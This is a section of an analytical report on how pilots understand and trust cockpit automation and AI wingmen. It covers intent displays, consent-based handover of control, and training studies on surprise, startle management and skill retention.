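Designers can also show details in layers. DLR's assistant gives each airport an overall rating and coloured icons for six groups of factors, such as wind and runway, and the pilot can open a page that lists every factor. Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz describe a similar tool in *Evaluation of an Alternate Airport Assistant Prototype*. The tool marks unsuitable runways in red and, when the pilot points at one, gives the reason, such as too much crosswind or too little room to stop. Fourteen pilots rated the tool favourably overall, but they saw it over a video link and could not operate it themselves.

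The timing of advice may matter as much as the explanation. In the diversion experiment with 32 airline pilots, Zhang and colleagues found recommendations useful when they confirmed or challenged an option the pilot already had in mind. A pilot who sees the recommendation first has no independent view to compare it with. This favours showing pilots the relevant facts early and a recommendation later, if there is time.

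### What it will do next, or why?

A pilot who knows an autopilot's mode, or the reasons for its choice, still has to work out where the aircraft will go. A display of intent shows the path directly. For example, a vertical-path display draws the expected climb or descent from the side, so the pilot can see whether the aircraft is due to level off. Rushby's proposed light beside the altitude window is a simpler version of the same idea.

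The table applies both approaches to events described earlier. None of these displays was tested in the events themselves.

| Event | What a display of intent could show | What a display of reasons could show |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft climbs away from its new altitude, 1989 | A climb with no level-off | The new altitude is below a stored number, so the capture has ended |
| Aircraft stays level at its top of descent | A level path beyond the expected descent point | The computer has the wrong cruising altitude |
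| Lion Air 610 | More nose-down movement | MCAS is responding to one sensor |
| X-62A banks right to turn left | A diving turn to the left | Perhaps nothing a pilot could read in time |

In the 1989 incident, a display of what the automation would do next would have been more useful than an explanation, because the crew could have seen the problem without knowing the capture rule. The Lion Air crew already felt the nose going down and needed to know the cause. In the case where the aircraft stayed level, a display of the path could have alerted the crew, but they would also have needed to know why it stayed level in order to correct the entry. Pilots therefore seem to need to see what the automation will do mainly so they can notice a surprise, and to need an explanation to deal with it.

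The case for displays of intent is stronger for a learned agent, because its actions may have no simple explanation. Taylor describes a prototype for pilots whose aircraft an AI agent flies in a dogfight. In a virtual-reality headset, one symbol showed whether the agent classed its position as offensive, neutral or defensive. A number showed its chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, as estimated by a separate program. A third cue showed the direction and force of a manoeuvre a few seconds in advance.

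Pilots found the first symbol useful, though some wanted to see it only when the aircraft was on the defensive. The chance of winning was hard to calculate reliably. The manoeuvre cue did not fully work during the evaluation, so we can conclude little from the trial about whether showing intent helps.

The agents reassessed the fight several times a second, faster than a pilot can follow, so the display had to slow the changes down. But a slowed display may show a manoeuvre that the agent has already abandoned. This is less likely to be a problem on an airliner, where the planned path usually stays the same for minutes.

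People may also want to check an agent's intentions against its reasons. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers judged computer agents by whether the agents had identified the relevant aircraft and made plans that suited them. They often judged that the agents fell short of good controlling practice, and based their trust on that. The study involved controllers, not pilots, but their approach could catch an agent that chose a reasonable action for a bad reason.

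### Who decides on a handover?

Vogl and colleagues found clearer benefits from voluntary handover than from either display. In the voluntary sessions, a switch turned red to suggest giving a task to the automation and green to suggest taking it back, and the aviator decided whether to follow the suggestion. In the forced sessions, the system moved tasks back and forth by itself, and the aviator could not overrule it or automate anything else.

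| Measure | Forced | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension (0–1) | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Perceiving the current state (0–1) | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Score on the radio task | 44.3 | 69.2 |
| Viewing time on the fuel task while automated | 25.6% | 13.0% |

All four differences are statistically significant. People probably remember better which tasks are automated if they pressed the switches themselves, and a pilot in mode confusion lacks this knowledge. But aviators also became slightly worse at reporting the current state of the tasks.

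The researchers interpret the shorter viewing time as better calibrated trust, but it could equally reflect complacency. The automation's target performance was the same in both conditions, and the study did not establish how much checking it warranted. Viewing time did not differ significantly in the other three tasks, nor did scores on the trust questionnaires.

It is reasonable to let pilots decide whether to hand over control when there is time. Vogl and colleagues call this "autonomy-by-consent" and would keep forced takeovers for emergencies such as an imminent collision. The conflict between pilot control and forced takeover is sharpest in combat, where pilots have the most reason to want control but may be least able to answer a request for consent because they are overloaded, unconscious or too slow.

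The F-16 dive described earlier shows what asking would cost. The collision avoidance system would take over at about 2,100 feet, with the aircraft losing 540 feet per second. If it first had to give the pilot five seconds to approve, the response time TCAS assumes, it would have to ask at:

2,100 feet + (5 seconds × 540 feet per second) = 4,800 feet

At that height, a pilot attacking a ground target may intend to continue the dive, so many of the requests would be a nuisance. An unconscious pilot would not answer them.

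Between consent and compulsion there are other arrangements, which differ mainly in what happens if the pilot does nothing.

| Arrangement | If the pilot does nothing | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Automation asks for approval | It does not act | An incapacitated pilot gets no help |
| Automation acts unless the pilot objects | It acts after a delay | The pilot misses the notice, or the delay is too long |
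| Automation acts at once, but the pilot can overrule it | It acts immediately | The takeover surprises the pilot |
| Automation acts and the pilot cannot overrule it | It acts immediately | Nobody can correct its mistake |

The Army experiment compared only automation that asked for approval with automation that acted and gave no chance to object, so its results don't show whether pilots would do badly with a forced takeover that they could reverse. A pilot can also consent in advance, by switching on a protective system before the flight and learning when it will act. This keeps the pilot informed without requiring an answer in the last few seconds.

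Consent becomes harder to manage with several uncrewed wingmen. If four of them each send an approval request every two minutes, the pilot gets one every 30 seconds on average. Many of those decisions could be made before the mission, so that the pilot has to approve only the most consequential ones, such as firing a weapon.

Handing control back needs just as much care. The Army software returned a task when it calculated that the aviator had capacity to spare. It calculated this from the tasks alone, so the result would have been the same if the aviator had fainted.

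## What can training do?

Airlines and air forces can change their training without waiting for new displays or new rules about handovers. Training might help pilots understand the automation, cope with surprises, keep up their flying skills and work with AI. The evidence on the first three comes from conventional automation and simulators, but training for work with AI is mostly still being planned.

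### Knowing what a mode will do

Some courses teach pilots only which buttons to press in a set of standard procedures. Mauro and colleagues object that this leaves pilots unprepared for conditions the procedures don't cover. They think a pilot should know, for each mode, what it controls, which data it uses, what its target is, and what it does when it reaches the target or fails to. They don't think pilots need to know the engineering in detail. The table gives this information for altitude capture during a climb, on the autopilot from the 1989 incident.

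| Question | Answer for altitude capture |
|---|---|
| What does it control? | The aircraft's pitch, to flatten the climb |
| Which data does it use? | Altitude, rate of climb, and the altitude it stored when the capture began |
| Which target does it pursue? | The altitude in the selection window |
| What happens when it reaches the target? | It changes to a mode that holds the altitude |
| What if the target becomes invalid? | If the pilot selects an altitude below the stored one, it returns to vertical speed mode and climbs without limit |

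The last answer would have helped the 1989 crew. Even without seeing the stored altitude, a pilot who knows about the exception has a reason to check the mode display after changing the altitude during a capture and to be ready to start the descent another way.

Mauro and colleagues recommend this kind of teaching but did not test it. The source of pilots' training made no more difference to their explanations than experience did. This suggests that existing courses leave gaps, but it doesn't show that the four questions would fill them. An airline could test that fairly cheaply by teaching half of a class this way and asking everyone to explain the same scenarios several months later.

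### Practising without knowing what comes next

Pilots also have to use their knowledge when they do not expect to need it. Landman and colleagues tested 20 airline pilots who had just practised eight recoveries, four of them from stalls. Each pilot then faced the same stall twice, once with a warning and once without, and the researchers checked whether they followed four parts of the recommended procedure.

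| Part of the procedure | Pilots who did it when warned | Pilots who did it when surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the autothrottle first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Start by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | **6 of 20** |
| Push far enough and long enough to avoid further stall warnings | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the trim to help lower the nose | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

None of the 20 pilots followed more of the stall recovery procedure when surprised than when warned. All of them still recovered safely, losing an average of about 1,690 feet of altitude when surprised and 1,510 when warned. Many had trouble with the procedure even when they knew the stall was coming, so the short practice session had not made them proficient. More practice might have helped them follow the procedure better when surprised.

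The same team then tested whether a different kind of practice would help. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated twin-propeller light aircraft, a type few of them knew well. Each flew 14 short practice runs in which an engine or the rudder failed. Ten pilots knew beforehand what would fail and flew nearly identical runs one after another. For the other ten, the researchers mixed up the failures, changed the wind and the timing, and at first said only that something would go wrong.

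In the main test, one engine gradually lost power and the rudder then lost most of its effect. An aircraft with uneven thrust tends to roll and turn towards the weaker engine, and at low speed the controls may not be strong enough to stop it. The pilots had to keep their speed up or reduce power on the good engine as they came in to land. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four pilots in the predictable-practice group lost control completely. Three in that group had responded to a loss of roll control by adding power, which made it worse.

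Varied and predictable practice each took about 30 minutes of flying time, but pilots took longer to identify failures during varied practice. An instructor who judged the two methods by pilots' performance in the lesson might therefore choose predictable practice, even though it prepared them much less well for the test.

The benefit did not extend to every kind of surprise. In another test, the airspeed indicator slowly began to read too low. Neither group had practised for this, and the two did about equally well. The varied practice seems to have taught pilots how uneven thrust behaves rather than how to cope with the unexpected in general. The tests also came straight after the practice, so we don't know how long the advantage would last.

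Instructors could apply the same principle to automation surprises, although neither experiment involved one. For example, they could give crews altitude changes at different points before and during a capture, so that the aircraft sometimes levels off and sometimes doesn't. The crews would then have to work out what determines whether it levels off.

### Techniques for calming down

Another approach is to teach pilots what to do in the first moments after any startle or surprise. EASA commissioned a project on this from NLR, the Netherlands aerospace research centre, which worked with the airline KLM. NLR's *Startle Effect Management* (2018) describes a technique with three steps, named after the steps KLM pilots already use to recover an aircraft from an extreme attitude:

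- **Unload:** Push back into the seat, breathe deeply, relax the muscles, and ask the other pilot by name how they are.
- **Roll:** Say aloud what you see, hear, feel and smell before deciding what it means.
- **Power:** Consider what could happen next, look for missing or conflicting information, and make a decision.

Forty-four KLM pilots, all volunteers, had an hour and a half in the classroom, then coaching in a simulator. The researchers observed 19 of them before and after the whole course. They faced an electrical failure that blanked some of their screens the first time and a lightning strike that froze the autopilot's control panel the second time.

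| Behaviour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed calm | 17 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Called out observations before interpreting them | 8 of 19 | 16 of 19 |
| Checked on the other pilot | 4 of 19 | 13 of 19 |
| Breathed deeply, among the 15 with usable video | 0 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

NLR reports that only the second of these changes was statistically significant, but by the same test, its published counts for checking on the other pilot and for deep breathing are significant too. The bigger problem is that the only clear improvements were in steps of the technique, which pilots had learned that day. Whether they also made better decisions is unknown, because the instructors stopped most of the scenarios before a decision was complete. The study also had no untrained group for comparison, and the lightning strike may simply have been easier to handle than the blank screens.

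Right after the course, 39 of the 44 pilots said they would probably or definitely use the technique. Two months later, 18 answered a follow-up questionnaire. Nine of them had been startled or surprised in flight since the course, but only one had used the technique to control their emotions when it happened. Seven said they had used it in other circumstances and that it had calmed them. NLR suggests that one session is not enough, and that a pilot may find it hard to use the technique beside a colleague who has never learned it.

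The technique could also take time that a crew doesn't have. NLR tells pilots not to use it while the aircraft is out of control, during terrain or traffic warnings, or when they are in immediate danger themselves. Nobody seems to have published timings of the steps, but later experiments suggest that such techniques can distract pilots from flying.

In *Testing the applicability of a checklist-based startle management method in the simulator*, twelve pilots used a method called COOL (calm down, observe, outline, lead). They rated it 4 out of 5 for usefulness, but had difficulty dealing with immediate threats before starting it. Landman, quoted in PsyPost's *A mnemonic procedure could improve decision making in pilots* (2020), said stress or eagerness had led some pilots to begin the steps when they had more pressing problems. Halldale's *First Look* reports that several pilots found another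 method, Reset, too long. They often left out the steps of moving back and relaxing their muscles.

Researchers responded with a shorter method called ABC (aviate, breathe, check), which puts control of the aircraft first. *Easy as ABC* explains that some pilots thought the four steps of COOL had added too much to their workload. In the new experiment, 25 airline pilots had classroom training on startle and surprise, and 13 of them also learned ABC. *Training Startle and Surprise Management On The Flight Deck* reports that ABC had no significant effect on how well they flew, their stress or their mental effort. Pilots did use ABC more often after a sudden upset than pilots in earlier research had used COOL, but that doesn't show that ABC helps them. A group of 13 is also too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

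NLR also estimated whether its course would pay for itself at an airline with 3,000 pilots and 150,000 flights a year. At the European accident rate NLR used, such an airline would expect 0.06 fatal accidents a year. NLR assumed that the training would prevent 35% of those that involved startle or surprise. But its two ways of estimating how many accidents involve them gave 1% and 66%, so the value of the accidents avoided could be very low or quite high:

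low estimate: 0.06 × 1% × 35% × €190 million per accident = about €40,000 a year

high estimate: 0.06 × 66% × 35% × €223 million per accident = about €3.1 million a year

NLR's own high figure is €4.2 million, which doesn't follow from the inputs it gives. The course would cost about €7.4 million to introduce and €0.7 million a year after that. The airline would recover its money in roughly three years on the high estimate, but never on the low one unless the training also brought other savings, such as fewer unnecessary diversions. The 35% is also an assumption, and the KLM experiment didn't measure it.

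### Keeping up flying skills

Bainbridge expected operators to lose skills they rarely used. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014). The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft fairly well by hand, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that hand-flying requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next on the route and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

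In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand using only basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew it less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice mattered more than total experience. The earlier study does not contradict this or show that practice is unnecessary, because a pilot can fly less precisely than before and still satisfy an examiner. Neither study followed the same pilots over several years, which would be the most direct way to measure how skills decline.

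The experiment on varied practice also suggests that pilots need more than control skills. Both groups improved by about the same amount at steering the aircraft smoothly. The difference between nine successful landings and two came mainly from how well the pilots understood the problem. Similarly, the Air France 447 crew had to recognise a stall before they could use their skill at recovering from one.

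The FAA encourages more flying by hand, as the NTSB did after the Asiana accident. The FAA's 2022 guidance on flight path management also covers monitoring and managing automation. How pilots practise matters as much as how often. If the flight director shows them where to steer and the map shows where they are, flying an approach by hand gives them more practice at handling the aircraft than at working these things out for themselves. To practise that thinking, they would have to do without some of these aids, in a simulator or when traffic and weather allow.

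### Training with AI teammates

Air forces plan to build trust in uncrewed wingmen mainly through practice. Frank Kendall, the former Air Force secretary who flew in the X-62A, recommended simulations and exercises as the next step, saying that pilots have to "accumulate a basis for trust over time" (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*).

A US Navy instructor, Lieutenant Commander Mark Jbeily, thinks simulation won't be enough to prepare pilots to fly with uncrewed wingmen. In TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen*, he compares this training to missile training, in which pilots fire a real missile on a test range so that they are comfortable firing one in combat. He accepts that much of the training must be simulated, because the wingmen may fly dozens or hundreds of miles away, out of the pilot's sight. Jbeily also wants to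 be able to ask after a flight why a wingman did something, as he would with a human colleague. That may be difficult if a learned policy controls the wingman.

Tucker (2026) reports in *Will airmen trust AI?* that Air Force leaders and operators will need new doctrine and permissions, as well as training, to become comfortable with AI agents. Doctrine is the official guidance on how forces should fight, and permissions determine what an agent may do without asking. Both affect training because pilots can't realistically practise delegating tasks until they know which ones they will be allowed to delegate.

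No published trial yet seems to show whether such training makes pilots rely on AI more appropriately. Comfort would be a poor measure of success, since a pilot can be comfortable with an agent that is about to make a mistake. A useful trial would give two groups the same number of hours with the same wingmen, but let only one group see them fail in various ways. The researchers could then introduce a new kind of failure and count how often each group rejected bad advice and accepted good advice.

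The last of Mauro's four questions, what the system will do when it can't achieve its aim, will be the hardest to answer for a learned agent, because nobody may be able to give a general answer. Instructors could show pilots examples of failures instead.

### Trust can grow faster than understanding

Practice with a system may build trust without building much understanding. The captains in Mauro's study averaged about 9,400 hours in automated aircraft, and the first officers about 2,100. The captains rated the flight management system as more reliable, more predictable and easier to understand than the first officers did, but they explained the scenarios no better. However, the study compared the two groups at only one time, and captains may differ from first officers in other ways.

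A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose a pilot's rule for predicting a mode is wrong, but fails only once in 500 flights. The chance of flying 100 times without seeing it fail is:

(499 ÷ 500)^100 = about 82%

Most pilots would then have evidence from 100 flights for a wrong rule. An instructor can produce the exception in the first hour of a simulator session, whereas pilots may encounter it later, or never, in ordinary flying. An exercise in which the uncrewed wingmen always perform well would not show pilots the exception.

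Experience can also improve understanding. Scheff, Phillips and colleagues (2023) interviewed more than two dozen US Navy and Marine Corps pilots for *Lessons Learned from Aviators to Support Advanced Teaming and Training*. Most of the pilots knew conventional automation far better than AI. They lost trust when a system did something unexpected, and some quickly took back control. With more practice, they often found that they had misunderstood the system or its limits, and their trust recovered. The pilots seem to have learned from these surprises, but they needed to be able to find out why each one had happened.

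### When the software changes

Training can also go out of date. The pilots told Scheff and colleagues that simulators usually received new software many months after the aircraft did, sometimes six to 12 months, which they blamed on the way the military writes its contracts. If the aircraft received an update every three months, a simulator that far behind would be two to four versions out of date. A lesson that was accurate for the old version could then lead a pilot to expect the wrong behavior from the aircraft.

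At best, the pilots received a briefing from someone who knew the new system. More often, they had to read slides or documents on their own, and the material could be classified and run to thousands of pages. At worst, they discovered a change during flight, which the researchers call "adventure" learning. Aircraft in the same fleet could also have different versions of the system, so pilots had to remember which version they were flying with.

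The pilots preferred to learn a new system by itself first, then in a simulator with other tasks, and finally in flight. Scheff and colleagues propose an online training system that could deliver lessons with each update. They haven't tested whether it works, and some of them have a commercial interest in it because they work for companies that develop training or AI products. Still, the delay the pilots describe is a real obstacle, and it would matter more with AI agents, whose behaviour can change unexpectedly when developers retrain them.

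### Training or redesign?

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a partnership between US government agencies and the airline industry to prevent accidents, believes that training alone has not removed pilots' errors with automation. The Asiana and Ethiopian Airlines accidents support this, because giving the crews information beforehand did not ensure that they could deal with the problem under pressure.

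The usual argument for training is that design changes take years to reach a fleet. Manufacturers have to develop and certify them, and airlines may keep older aircraft for decades. Pilots flying those aircraft need to know about the hidden exceptions in the automation now. This is a good reason to train pilots in the meantime, but it doesn't justify leaving the design unchanged.

The reply is weaker for software that developers can update quickly. In the squadrons that Scheff and colleagues studied, changes reached the aircraft well before the training for them. If developers can correct an AI agent's fault within weeks, it makes little sense to spend months teaching pilots to work around it. But pilots will still need to learn how the corrected version behaves, preferably before they fly with it.
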